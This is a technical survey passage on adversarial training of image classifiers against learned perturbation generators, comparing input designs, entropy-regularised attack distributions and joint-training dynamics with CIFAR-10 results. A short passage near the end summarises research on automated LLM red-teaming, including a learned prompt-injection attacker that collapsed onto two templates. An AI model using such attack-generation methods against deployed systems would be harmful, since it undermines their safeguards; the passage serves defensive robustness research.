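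A generator that receives only the gradient also outputs almost the same perturbation for every image the classifier is confident about. With two classes, the gradient of the probability contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999, so the generator's input is close to zero for all of these images. Including the image in the input lets the generator distinguish them.

### The image and the gradient together

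Jiang and colleagues compared three inputs in their learning-to-learn study, known as L2L. The first generator received the image, and the second received the image and the gradient of the loss. The third applied the second generator twice, with the same weights both times:

$$\delta^{1} = g\left(x, \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y);\phi\right)$$

$$\delta^{2} = \Pi_S\left(\delta^{1} + g\left(x+\delta^{1}, \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{1}, y);\phi\right)\right)$$

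The second gradient shows how the loss changes at the point the first step reached, which helps where the loss curves. But this gradient depends on $\delta^1$, and therefore on $\phi$, so an exact update of the generator has to include second derivatives of the classifier's loss. The group stopped at two steps because backpropagating through a longer chain would have taken too much computation.

The classifier was a 34-layer wide residual network, and the generator was a convolutional network that kept the image at full resolution throughout. The CIFAR-10 results below use a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255. Each L2L accuracy is the worst of five runs.

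| Training attack | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, image | 94.53% | 0.01% | not given | 294 |
| Generator, image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| Generator, two steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | not given | 1,311 |

Training with the two generators with gradients took 47% and 61% as long as PGD training. Ordinary training took 107 seconds per epoch. Both generators were also strong attacks on their own classifiers. The one-step generator lowered its classifier's accuracy to 49.7%, compared with 51.2% under 20-step PGD. The two-step generator lowered its classifier's accuracy to 52.7%, within one percentage point of the accuracy under 100-step PGD.

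The advantage over PGD in robust accuracy is less certain. Jiang and colleagues quoted the PGD accuracies from Mądry's group instead of training that network themselves. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later reported 55.1% for the same type of network with better-tuned PGD training. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues did train their own PGD baseline, which reached 23.8% against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 28.7% for the one-step generator and 31.0% for the two-step one.

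A slimmer generator that shrank the image inside the network cut the one-step method's training time from about 620 to 480 seconds per epoch, but training became less stable. The group suspected that shrinking the image lost information. With the slim generator, the two-step method's accuracy fell to 75.4% on clean images and 46.1% under 20-step PGD. The one-step method still reached 53.0% under the same attack.

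### Why the image alone can fail

Using the slim generator did not make the image-only classifier in L2L more robust to PGD. Its accuracy was 28.4% under FGSM but again 0.01% under PGD. Training had evidently taught the classifier to handle the generator's perturbations without making it robust.

Jia and colleagues recorded a similar failure during training. They used a generator to choose the starting point for an FGSM step, and in one version the generator received only the image. The classifier's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 41.8% at its best checkpoint to 13.7% at the end of training, while its clean accuracy rose from 73.3% to 89.6%. Its final accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. Rising clean accuracy and falling robustness are also the signs of catastrophic overfitting.

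This probably happened because the generator lagged behind the classifier, as in the earlier example of the weight that changed sign. Each image's perturbation stays the same until the generator's weights change, so the classifier can learn to neutralise it.

Wang and Yu's results support this explanation, because they made an image-only generator work by training it harder. They minimised an equally weighted sum of the clean loss and the loss under the generator's attack. When they updated both networks at the same rate, the classifier became too strong for the generator. Training settled at points where the generator seemed unable to improve, although more gradient steps would have made it stronger. They therefore took five gradient steps for the generator on each batch for every classifier update. They also added a term to the classifier's objective that penalised weights at which the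 generator's gradient was large.

Their generator-trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 91.1% on clean images and 44.3% under ten-step PGD at 8/256, compared with 75.3% and 41.2% for their own PGD-trained network. The 44.3% is far above L2L's 0.01%, but a longer search might have lowered it further. Accuracy had already fallen by 28 points between one-step FGSM, where it was 72.8%, and ten-step PGD, compared with six points for the PGD-trained network. The PGD baseline was also weak, since Mądry and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. On MNIST, where PGD training works very well, the generator-trained network had an accuracy of 87.1% under PGD, compared with 92.9% for the PGD-trained network.

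Wang and Yu left out the gradient on purpose because it makes the two networks' updates depend on each other in complicated ways. They also thought that an attacker without access to the classifier was a better model of transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, each network was least accurate on PGD images made to attack a copy trained by the same method, scoring 66.7% for the generator-trained network and 55.7% for the PGD-trained one.

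They also tried generators that received no image. One received random noise, and another received only the correct label, so after training it could output only ten perturbations, one per class. The first column of results shows how far each generator lowered the accuracy of a fixed, ordinary classifier from its original 91.6%. The second shows how robust a new classifier became when trained together with each generator.

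| Generator's input | Fixed classifier's accuracy under the generator | New classifier's accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Image, narrow network | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| Image, wide network | 6.1% | 33.4% |
| Random noise | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| Label | 11.2% | 37.7% |

A generator's strength against a fixed classifier hardly predicted how useful it was in training. The wide image network was nearly as damaging as PGD, which left 1.3% accuracy, but training against the wide network gave the least robust classifier of the four. Wang and Yu concluded that the step sizes and number of updates for each network mattered more than the architecture. A classifier may learn as much from a small set of perturbations that keeps changing as from a detailed attack that changes in the same way.

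### Keeping the output within the limit

Wang and Yu used the same scaled tanh as Jiang and colleagues. If $a$ is the raw output for one pixel value, the perturbation is $\epsilon\tanh(a)$, and its slope with respect to $a$ is

$$\epsilon\left(1 - \tanh^2(a)\right)$$

At $a = 0$ the slope is $\epsilon$, but at $a = 3$, where the perturbation has reached 99.5% of the limit, it is about $0.01\epsilon$. The strongest perturbations tend to be at the limit, as they are in FGSM, so a successful generator ends up where the slope is small. It is then slow to reverse the perturbation of a pixel when the classifier changes.

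Clipping the raw output to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ makes this problem worse, because the slope is exactly zero outside those limits. A pixel value that starts outside them can return only if updates for other pixels or images happen to move it back. A size penalty has no flat region and lets the perturbation vary in size between images, but the developer has to tune $c$ and gives up both a fixed perturbation set and a loss that the two players share.

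### A starting point for an FGSM step

Jia and colleagues avoided relying on the generator for the whole perturbation. In their method, FGSM-SDI, a small three-layer generator receives the image and the sign of its gradient and outputs a starting point $\eta$ within the limits. An ordinary FGSM step then starts from there:

$$\delta = \Pi_S\left(\eta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right)$$

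The sign of each gradient component is +1 or −1 however small the component is, so confident classifications do not shrink the generator's input as they do in Lee and colleagues' design. The last step also uses the classifier's current gradient, which limits the damage if the generator has not adapted to the classifier's latest changes.

However, the formula limits which pixels the generator can learn from. The sign function has zero derivative everywhere except at zero, where it has none, so the generator's gradient can flow only through the first term, $\eta$, and only for pixel values that the projection does not clip. For example, with a step of $\alpha = \epsilon$, a pixel value that starts at $0.5\epsilon$ and moves up is clipped from $1.5\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, so a small change in $\eta$ has no effect. If it moves down, it ends at $-0.5\epsilon$ and contributes to the gradient. With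 this step size, the generator learns only from pixels where the FGSM step and $\eta$ have opposite signs.

Jia and colleagues tested each input separately on CIFAR-10. The accuracies under attack are for the best checkpoint, except in the final column, which is for the last checkpoint.

| Generator's input | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
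| Image | 73.3% | 41.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Sign of the gradient | 86.1% | 48.4% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| Both | 84.9% | 52.5% | 48.5% | 47.9% |

The gradient prevented the collapse, and adding the image raised accuracy under AutoAttack by a further four points. This is the best direct evidence for using both inputs, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

FGSM-SDI and two-step PGD both compute two input gradients per image. Training with two-step PGD took 77 minutes and reached 44.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FGSM-SDI took 83 minutes and reached 48.5%. Ten-step PGD reached 48.7% but took 265 minutes. FGSM from a random start took only 51 minutes, but its accuracy was 37.1% at its best checkpoint and later fell to zero. On a wide residual network, FGSM-SDI reached 51.2% in 533 minutes, and ten-step PGD reached 51.7% in 1,914 minutes.

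The FGSM-SDI group tried updating the generator once every 1 to 40 classifier updates and chose once every 20. More frequent generator updates took longer and gave less robust classifiers. Wang and Yu instead needed several generator updates for each classifier update. A plausible reason is that FGSM-SDI uses two up-to-date gradients from the classifier, while Wang and Yu's generator can adapt to changes in the classifier only by having its weights updated.

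A good starting point does not rule out catastrophic overfitting. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) started FGSM from the result of a seven-step PGD search, which should be at least as strong as a learned start. Training still collapsed when $\epsilon$ was large enough, although it sometimes recovered for a while.

### Learning the steps of the search

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, kept all ten steps of the search and learned the rule for each step. They had found PGD's fixed step size limited its performance. On MNIST, choosing a new step size each time raised a trained classifier's accuracy under PGD from 87.3% to 88.7%, but the extra loss calculations made this impractical for regular use.

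Their replacement is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It treats every pixel value separately and uses the same weights for all of them:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image.
2. For each pixel value, combine its gradient with a memory of ten numbers.
3. Turn the memory into a change to that pixel value.
4. Project the perturbation back onto $S$, and repeat.

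The network has only 120 weights. Ten bring the gradient into the memory, 100 update the memory, and ten turn the memory into a step. Xiong and Hsieh removed the constant terms that such networks usually have, because these would keep changing the image even after the gradient reached zero at a maximum. They trained the network on the loss after every step, multiplying the loss after step $t$ by $t$, so that it learned to raise the loss early as well as at the end.

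The learned rule was faster than PGD as an attack. On one PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, ten learned steps lowered accuracy to 41.1%, while ten steps of PGD lowered it to 42.3% and a hundred to 40.8%. Training on the learned rule brought small gains. A wide residual network trained this way had a lowest accuracy of 46.0% across five attacks, compared with 45.1% for PGD training. With TRADES, which also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, the learned rule raised this figure from 52.7% to 54.1%.

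The recurrent network still computes ten gradients per image, so it saves little of the search's computation. Its advantage over larger generators is that it has few weights to train. Xiong and Hsieh compared it with L2LDA, an earlier method that applies a convolutional generator repeatedly. L2LDA has 500,944 weights and took 1,972 seconds per epoch, while the recurrent network took 269 seconds. L2LDA's lowest accuracy on the wide residual network was 44.2%, slightly below that of plain PGD training.

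### Work since 2021

Few recent papers still train a classifier against a perturbation generator, partly because of the extra computation. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) objects that training FGSM-SDI's generator greatly reduces efficiency. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) argues that a random start with a suitable step size can give comparable robustness with less computation.

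The five researchers who developed FGSM-SDI also worked with two others on a method without a generator, FGSM-PGI, proposed in 2022. It starts the FGSM step from gradient information saved earlier in training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods under identical conditions, and none of them uses a perturbation generator. A new generator would have to improve on results like those for CIFAR-10, where FGSM-PGI reached 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2,647 seconds and PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% in 7,027 seconds.

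Generators may still have an advantage in memory. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of larger images, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD training, probably because FGSM-PGI stores information for each training image. A generator stores what it learns in a fixed number of weights, however many images there are.

A recent successor, *The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), trains the generator in advance. The generator receives only the image and trains for ten epochs against a classifier that is reset to random weights at the start of each epoch. The resets are meant to stop the generator from specialising in one classifier. The generator is then frozen and used to alter the training images of a new classifier. This takes little compute, but because the generator is fixed before the new classifier starts training, it can't adapt to what that classifier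 learns.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 89.4% accurate on clean images and 25.1% under PGD. Training with random erasing and AugMix, two standard ways of varying images, gave 33.6% under PGD without the generator. Adding the generator raised this to 48.8% in one comparison and 51.2% in another. The group's PGD attack was probably too weak, so these figures likely overstate robustness. Their PGD-trained comparison network was 68.0% accurate under ten-step PGD but only 49.0% under FGSM, although ten steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM's single step. They did not test with AutoAttack.

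Researchers still build attack generators for classifiers whose weights are frozen. *GENADA* (2026) applies one repeatedly to time series, such as sensor readings, adding a new perturbation at each pass.

The studies used different classifiers and attacks, so each result in the table is best compared with the baseline next to it. All results are for CIFAR-10.

| Study | Generator's input | Output | Training cost | Result |
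|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Gradient | Perturbation with a size penalty | 3 to 4 times that of the fast gradient method | 80.3% clean accuracy (ordinary training: 77.5%); single-step attacks only |
| Jiang and colleagues | Image | Tanh scaled by $\epsilon$ | 294 seconds per epoch (PGD: 1,311) | 0.01% under 20-step PGD (quoted PGD baseline: 47.0%) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Image and gradient | Tanh scaled by $\epsilon$ | 618 seconds per epoch | 51.2% under 20-step PGD |
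| Jiang and colleagues | Image and gradient, twice | Two steps, projected onto $S$ | 805 seconds per epoch | 54.3% under 20-step PGD |
| Wang and Yu | Image | Tanh scaled by $\epsilon$ | Five generator steps per classifier update | 44.3% under ten-step PGD (PGD training: 41.2%) |
| Xiong and Hsieh | Gradient and memory, per pixel value | Ten steps, projected onto $S$ | 269 seconds per epoch (L2LDA: 1,972) | 46.0% under the worst of five attacks (PGD training: 45.1%) |
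| Jia and colleagues | Image and sign of the gradient | Starting point for FGSM | 83 minutes (ten-step PGD: 265) | 48.5% under AutoAttack (ten-step PGD: 48.7%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Image | Clipped perturbation from a frozen generator | Ten epochs of generator training in advance | 25.1% under a probably weak PGD attack (ordinary training: 0.4%) |

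## Generating a spread of attacks instead of one

Most of the generators compared so far return a single perturbation for each image and repeat it until one of the two networks changes. PGD gets some variety from its random starting point. A generator can get it from a random noise vector $z$, which it receives along with the image:

$$\delta = g(x, z; \phi)$$

Each draw of $z$ can produce a different perturbation, so for a fixed image the generator's outputs form a probability distribution $p(\delta)$ over $S$.

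### Why one perturbation may be too little

Dong and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on one attack can overfit to that attack's pattern, as happens with FGSM, and that a single search covers too little of $S$. They say that even PGD with random restarts returns perturbations that lie close together. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, PGD's perturbations for the same image were an average Euclidean distance of 1.56 apart, compared with 1.95 for draws from a learned distribution. But PGD's perturbations were hardly bunched, since two points drawn uniformly from an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 are about 1.42 apart.

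The order of play gives a better reason. Meunier and colleagues proved that randomising gains the attacker nothing against a fixed classifier, but it can help an attacker who has to move first. In their example of points on a line, if the attacker always moves the points at 0 to the right, a defender who knows this can choose the classifier that the move doesn't fool, and the error falls from 3/4 to 1/2. If the attacker flips a coin for each point instead, knowing the strategy doesn't help the defender, and the error stays at 3/4. In joint training, the classifier keeps updating against perturbations that the generator has already produced, so the generator is partly in the position of an attacker who moves first.

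### Why the distribution collapses

Dong and colleagues call their method adversarial distributional training. In its simplest form, the attacker chooses a distribution for each image and the defender minimises the average loss under it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]\right]$$

Here $p$ ranges over all distributions on $S$. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so

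$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] \le \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The attacker reaches the right-hand side by putting all the probability on a single worst perturbation, which turns the objective back into equation 2.1. If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, any mixture of them is also optimal, but no better than one of them alone. A generator trained only to raise the loss can therefore learn to ignore $z$.

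### The entropy term

To keep the distribution spread out, Dong and colleagues add its entropy, $H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}[\log p(\delta)]$, to the objective with a weight $\lambda$. The attacker's problem for one image becomes

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\left[L(\delta)\right] + \lambda H(p)$$

where $L(\delta)$ is short for $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. To find the best distribution, define

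$$p^*(\delta) = \frac{\exp(L(\delta)/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int_S \exp(L(\delta)/\lambda)\, d\delta$$

Taking logarithms gives $L(\delta) = \lambda \log p^*(\delta) + \lambda \log Z$. Substituting this into the attacker's objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\left[L(\delta)\right] + \lambda H(p) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(\delta)}{p^*(\delta)}\right]$$

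The last expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $p^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The optimum is therefore $p^*$, and the attacker's best value is $\lambda \log Z$. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same optimum for an attacker penalized for departing from the uniform distribution, which is the same problem up to a constant.

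Suppose there are only two candidate perturbations, with losses of 1.0 and 0.9. The ratio of their probabilities is $\exp(0.1/\lambda)$:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on the loss of 1.0 | Weight on the loss of 0.9 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |

A large $\lambda$ makes the attack close to random noise, and a small one returns it to the single worst point. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the average loss is 0.03 below the maximum, even though the attacker has solved its problem exactly. This shortfall is in addition to the amortisation gap, so a low training loss is weaker evidence that the loss at the worst perturbation is also low.

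In return, the classifier can get a better update. The gradient of $\lambda \log Z$ with respect to $\theta$ is the average of the weight gradients under $p^*$. In the earlier two-weight example, every perturbation tied, so $p^*$ is uniform and this average gives the update that lowered the worst-case loss. An update from a single draw can still raise that loss, so the benefit depends on averaging over enough draws.

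### Spreading attacks without a generator

A developer can also sample from such a distribution by adding random noise to each step of a PGD-like search, a technique called Langevin sampling. Xie and colleagues use it, and so does *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), which reports 57.2% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, against 56.8% for PGD training with early stopping. Each sample takes about as much computation as a PGD search, so a generator's possible advantage is speed.

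Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) prevent collapse without an entropy term. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, they derive optimal weights proportional to $\max(0, L(\delta) - \mu)$, where the threshold $\mu$ depends on how much smoothing the developer wants. Perturbations with a loss below $\mu$ get no weight, whereas the entropy term always leaves them some. Because the right threshold is unknown in practice, the group set $\mu$ to zero and sampled in proportion to the loss. In the two-candidate example, this gives weights of 0.53 and 0.47, which only slightly favours the stronger attack.

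Their CIFAR-10 classifier still reached 50.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 85.0% on clean images, compared with 48.1% and 83.8% for PGD training. But the method also adjusts the weight on the clean loss during training. With that weight fixed, accuracy under PGD was between 45.7% and 49.5%, so the spread of attacks can't account for all of the improvement.

### Three versions of the distribution

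Computing $p^*$ exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Dong and colleagues approximate it in three ways. The most direct gives every image its own distribution. For each pixel value $j$, it draws a standard normal number $r_j$ and sets

$$\delta_j = \epsilon \tanh(\mu_j + \sigma_j r_j)$$

On CIFAR-10 this takes 6,144 parameters per image, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each pixel value. The group fits them afresh for every batch with seven gradient steps, averaging over five noise draws at each step. Because $\delta$ is a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ once $r$ is drawn, backpropagation works as usual. The entropy is the average of

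$$-\log p(\delta) = \sum_j \left[\frac{r_j^2}{2} + \frac{\log 2\pi}{2} + \log\sigma_j + \log\left(1 - \tanh^2(\mu_j + \sigma_j r_j)\right) + \log\epsilon\right]$$

The term $\log\sigma_j$ rewards wider noise, and the tanh term penalises perturbations close to the limit. Near the limit, the scaled tanh saturates and the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. The tanh term still pulls saturated pixel values back, because its slope with respect to the raw output $a$ is $-2\tanh(a)$, which stays close to 2 in size there.

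The formula adds up 3,072 terms, so the two-candidate example can't be used to choose $\lambda$. Halving every $\sigma_j$ lowers the sum of the $\log\sigma_j$ terms by 2,129. At the group's setting of $\lambda = 0.01$, this would lower the attacker's objective by 21, far more than most attacks add to the cross-entropy. Code that averages over pixel values needs a $\lambda$ 3,072 times as large for the same effect, so a developer who copies a published value should check whether the code sums or averages.

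The next version replaces the separate fits with a generator that outputs all the means and standard deviations in one pass. Its inputs are the image, the gradient at the image, and the gradient at the FGSM-attacked image. The entropy formula stays the same, but training uses only one noise draw per image.

The last version feeds 64 random numbers into the generator along with the image and the two gradients, and the generator outputs the perturbation directly. This allows distributions of almost any shape, but there is no longer a formula for $p(\delta)$. The group therefore trains another network, $q$, to recover the noise from the perturbation, and maximises a lower bound on the entropy:

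$$H(p) \ge \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log q(z \mid g(x,z;\phi))\right] + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. If every $z$ leads to the same perturbation, $q$ can only guess and the bound is low. If different noise vectors lead to different perturbations, $q$ can tell them apart and the bound rises. But the differences don't have to be large. A generator could encode $z$ in faint details that $q$ can read and that make no difference to the attack.

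Dong and colleagues extended Danskin's theorem to distributions, so training can hold the attacker's best distribution fixed when updating the classifier. Their proof covers the versions that use means and standard deviations, as long as these stay within bounds, but not the generator that takes noise as input.

### What the spread gained

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255. Overall robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier gets it right under all six white-box attacks in the test.

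| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Overall robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 50.03% | 48.26% |
| Separate parameters for each image | 86.89% | 52.18% | 50.56% |
| Generator of means and standard deviations | 87.82% | 51.95% | 50.04% |
| Noise-fed generator | 88.00% | 52.28% | 49.81% |

All three versions beat the group's PGD training by 1.6 to 2.3 points, but under PGD attacks they lead a better-tuned baseline in the same paper by less than one point. Compared with PGD training, the version with separate parameters took nearly five times as long to train, and the two versions with generators took little more than half as long.

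A comparison with Jiang and colleagues' method isolates the effect of the spread better. Dong's group could not reproduce the published results, so they retrained that method with their own settings and the same classifier and generator architectures. The classifier trained with its single perturbation per image had 47.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with about 51.2% for those trained with either generator of distributions.

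The group suspects that the generators trail the separate parameters because a network of limited capacity cannot learn a suitable distribution for every image. This is plausible, but they did not test a larger generator, and the separate parameters may also have done better because each image's fit used seven steps and 35 noise draws. The results with the TRADES loss are evidence against the group's explanation. With the lower weight on the TRADES penalty, the generator of means and standard deviations reached 50.8% overall robustness and the separate parameters reached 49.1%. With the higher weight, the two were almost equal, at 54.1% and 54.2%. The extra freedom of the noise-fed generator did not improve overall robustness in any of these comparisons.

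Dong and colleagues also trained the generator of means and standard deviations with five values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Entropy and robustness generally rose with $\lambda$, but robustness stopped rising once $\lambda$ became too large. This fits the formula for $p^*$, which approaches uniform noise as $\lambda$ grows, and training on random noise gives little protection.

### Generators that see only noise

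In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) removed the image and the gradient from the generator's input. Their generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation, so the attacks on every image come from the same distribution. They clipped the output instead of using a final tanh, because the tanh pushed most pixel values to the limit and reduced variety.

Their generator maximises the optimal transport distance between the classifier's internal features for the clean and attacked images in a batch. This distance is the smallest total difference between paired features over all ways of matching one set to the other. The generator's objective includes neither cross-entropy nor an entropy term. The classifier minimises cross-entropy on the attacked images plus the same distance.

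The results on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the attack. CW is a gradient-based attack named after Carlini and Wagner. The PGD-trained network is the one Mądry and colleagues published.

| Attack | Noise-only generator | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 87.25% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| CW, 20 steps | 41.21% | 46.99% |
| CW, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |

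An 11.6-point lead under 20-step PGD becomes a 19-point deficit under 100-step CW. Accuracy was still falling steeply as the searches got longer, so true robust accuracy may be below 27.5%. Most of the apparent robustness came from the extra term in the classifier's loss. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 24.6% without that term, and 52.0% with it and a generator trained on ordinary cross-entropy.

To check diversity, Baytaş and Deb generated 100 attacks per test image and measured how far each moved the features from those of the clean image. The standard deviation of these distances held steady during training, which they took as evidence that diversity was preserved. Distances between the attacks themselves would have been a better measure, because attacks can move the features equally far in different directions, or different distances in the same direction.

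Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, rewarded variety directly. Their generator also receives only noise, and each of its perturbations has to work on most images. For each image $x_n$ in a batch, the loss includes

$$-d\left(f(x_n + \delta_n),\, f(x_n + \delta_{n'})\right)$$

where $\delta_n$ and $\delta_{n'}$ are two different perturbations from the batch, $f$ gives the classifier's output probabilities, and $d$ is the distance between them. Minimising this term pushes the generator towards perturbations that affect the same image differently. An entropy term, by contrast, only requires different pixel values, which may all exploit the same weakness.

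The price is a weaker attack. Mopuri's group counted how many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels made up 95% of the classifier's answers under attack, and measured how often the attack changed the answer:

| Weight on the diversity term | Answers changed | Labels covering 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

The classifier's weights stayed frozen, so these experiments don't show whether training on the more varied attacks makes a classifier more robust. In joint training, the term would weaken over time because a robust classifier gives similar outputs under every perturbation.

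### Detecting mode collapse

Mode collapse is the GAN failure mentioned earlier, in which many noise vectors produce nearly the same output. It is an optimal solution for an attack generator without a diversity term, so a high loss doesn't rule it out. If the generator collapses, joint training can cycle in the same way as Hamm and Mehra's retraining experiment.

A developer can check for collapse at regular checkpoints:

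1. Draw many noise vectors for the same image and measure the distances between the resulting perturbations. PGD restarts on the same classifier provide a reference.
2. Compare the classifier's outputs under these perturbations, since they can differ in their pixels and still have the same effect.
3. Compare perturbations across images, because a generator that ignores $x$ can look varied on any single image.
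4. Record the loss as well, because random noise passes every test of variety and does little damage.

Language models trained to write attacks on other models can produce less varied attacks as training goes on. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracked the average cosine distance between numerical representations of attacks with the same goal. In three training runs, that distance fell from 0.22–0.24 to about 0.14, while 17% to 34% of the attacks written during training succeeded.

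Collapse can also make a defence look better than it is. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a learned attacker concentrated on two templates. Training on its output reduced the success rate of attacks like those in the training data but did not improve robustness to other strategies. Tests therefore need to include kinds of attack that the generator did not produce.

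Entropy has the same weakness in text as in pixels. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) added an entropy bonus on the attacker's choice of tokens, the word fragments a language model outputs. The bonus increased diversity only slightly and was hard to tune, and the paper suggests rewarding the attacker for using different strategies instead. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) penalised similarity to a set of reference attacks, much as NAG separates pairs of perturbations. The attacker became slightly less successful on the kinds of task it had trained on and more successful on others, but with some settings the penalty made training fail completely.

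## Training the classifier and the generator together

Whatever a generator takes as input, and however varied its output, it has to learn to attack a classifier that is itself changing. Joint training handles this by updating the two networks in turn. As before, $F(\theta,\phi)$ is the average loss on the generator's attacks. Let $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\phi$ be the learning rates of the classifier and the generator. One round has six steps:

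1. Sample a batch of labelled images.
2. Run the generator on the batch and compute the classifier's loss on the attacked images. If the generator takes the input gradient, compute that first.
3. Keep the classifier fixed and move the generator's weights uphill, $\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi F$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if the generator gets several steps per round.
4. Run the updated generator again and treat its perturbations as ordinary training data.
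5. Move the classifier's weights downhill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta F$, often with the loss on clean images added.
6. Return to step 1 with a new batch.

A developer can skip step 4 and reuse the perturbations from step 2. One backward pass then gives both gradients, and the two updates are simultaneous instead of alternating.

*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the simplest version of this scheme. It replaces the generator with a single stored perturbation shared by all images, and updates the perturbation and the classifier once each per batch. It needs no inner loop because the perturbation keeps improving from batch to batch, as a generator's weights do.

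### Choosing the settings

More generator steps per round bring the generator closer to the inner maximum but take more computation. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, as a PGD step does, plus the generator's own passes. Wang and Yu took five steps per batch, which therefore required more computation than five steps of PGD. On MNIST they took 25 generator steps for every classifier update. They repeated the steps on the same batch so that the generator would learn damaging perturbations for those images. Jia and colleagues could update their generator far less often, probably because their attack ends with a fresh FGSM step.

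Giving the generator a higher learning rate serves a similar purpose without adding passes. Hamm and Mehra used $10^{-3}$ for the attack network and $10^{-4}$ for the classifier. Jiang and colleagues kept the generator's rate at $10^{-3}$ while lowering the classifier's from 0.1 in three stages, so the generator's rate rose relative to the classifier's. The two rates in Jiang and colleagues' setup are not directly comparable, because they trained the generator with Adam, which rescales each weight's step, and used gradient descent with momentum for the classifier.

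Training on clean images matters more with a generator than with an exact search, because a generator's perturbations can lower the loss, as the outdated generator's did in the worked example. If the classifier trained only on images perturbed this way, its task would be easier than classifying clean ones. Wang and Yu included the clean loss, while Jiang and colleagues trained only on attacked images.

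If the generator receives the input gradient, the developer must also decide whether to differentiate through that gradient. The classifier's weights affect the loss on the attacked image both directly and indirectly, by changing the gradient the generator receives and therefore the perturbation. Automatic differentiation follows both paths unless the developer blocks the indirect one. Hamm and Mehra showed that, when the attack is a plain gradient step, including the indirect path is equivalent to adding a penalty on the size of the classifier's input gradient. They regard this as an advantage because it makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes in the input.

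With the penalty, the classifier can also lower its training loss by making the gradient at the clean image uninformative, even if the loss stays high elsewhere in $S$. Blocking the second path stops training from directly rewarding this, avoids computing second derivatives and matches the update given by Danskin's theorem. If the generator receives only the gradient's sign, blocking the path makes no difference, because the sign has zero derivative almost everywhere.

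### Why the updates can circle

Joint training can fail even on a simple function. Let $f = uv$, where the defender chooses $u$ to minimise $f$ and the attacker chooses $v$ to maximise it. The only saddle point is $(0, 0)$. At $(1, 1)$ both slopes are 1, so simultaneous steps of 0.1 lead to $u = 0.9$ and $v = 1.1$. The squared distance from the saddle point grows from 2 to $0.81 + 1.21 = 2.02$.

The same thing happens at every step. With a step size of $\eta$, the new squared distance is

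$$(u - \eta v)^2 + (v + \eta u)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(u^2 + v^2)$$

The two players therefore spiral outwards, and after 100 steps of size 0.1 the squared distance is 5.41. A smaller step slows the spiral but does not stop it. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same function and a step size of 0.0001, which makes the path look like a closed circle.

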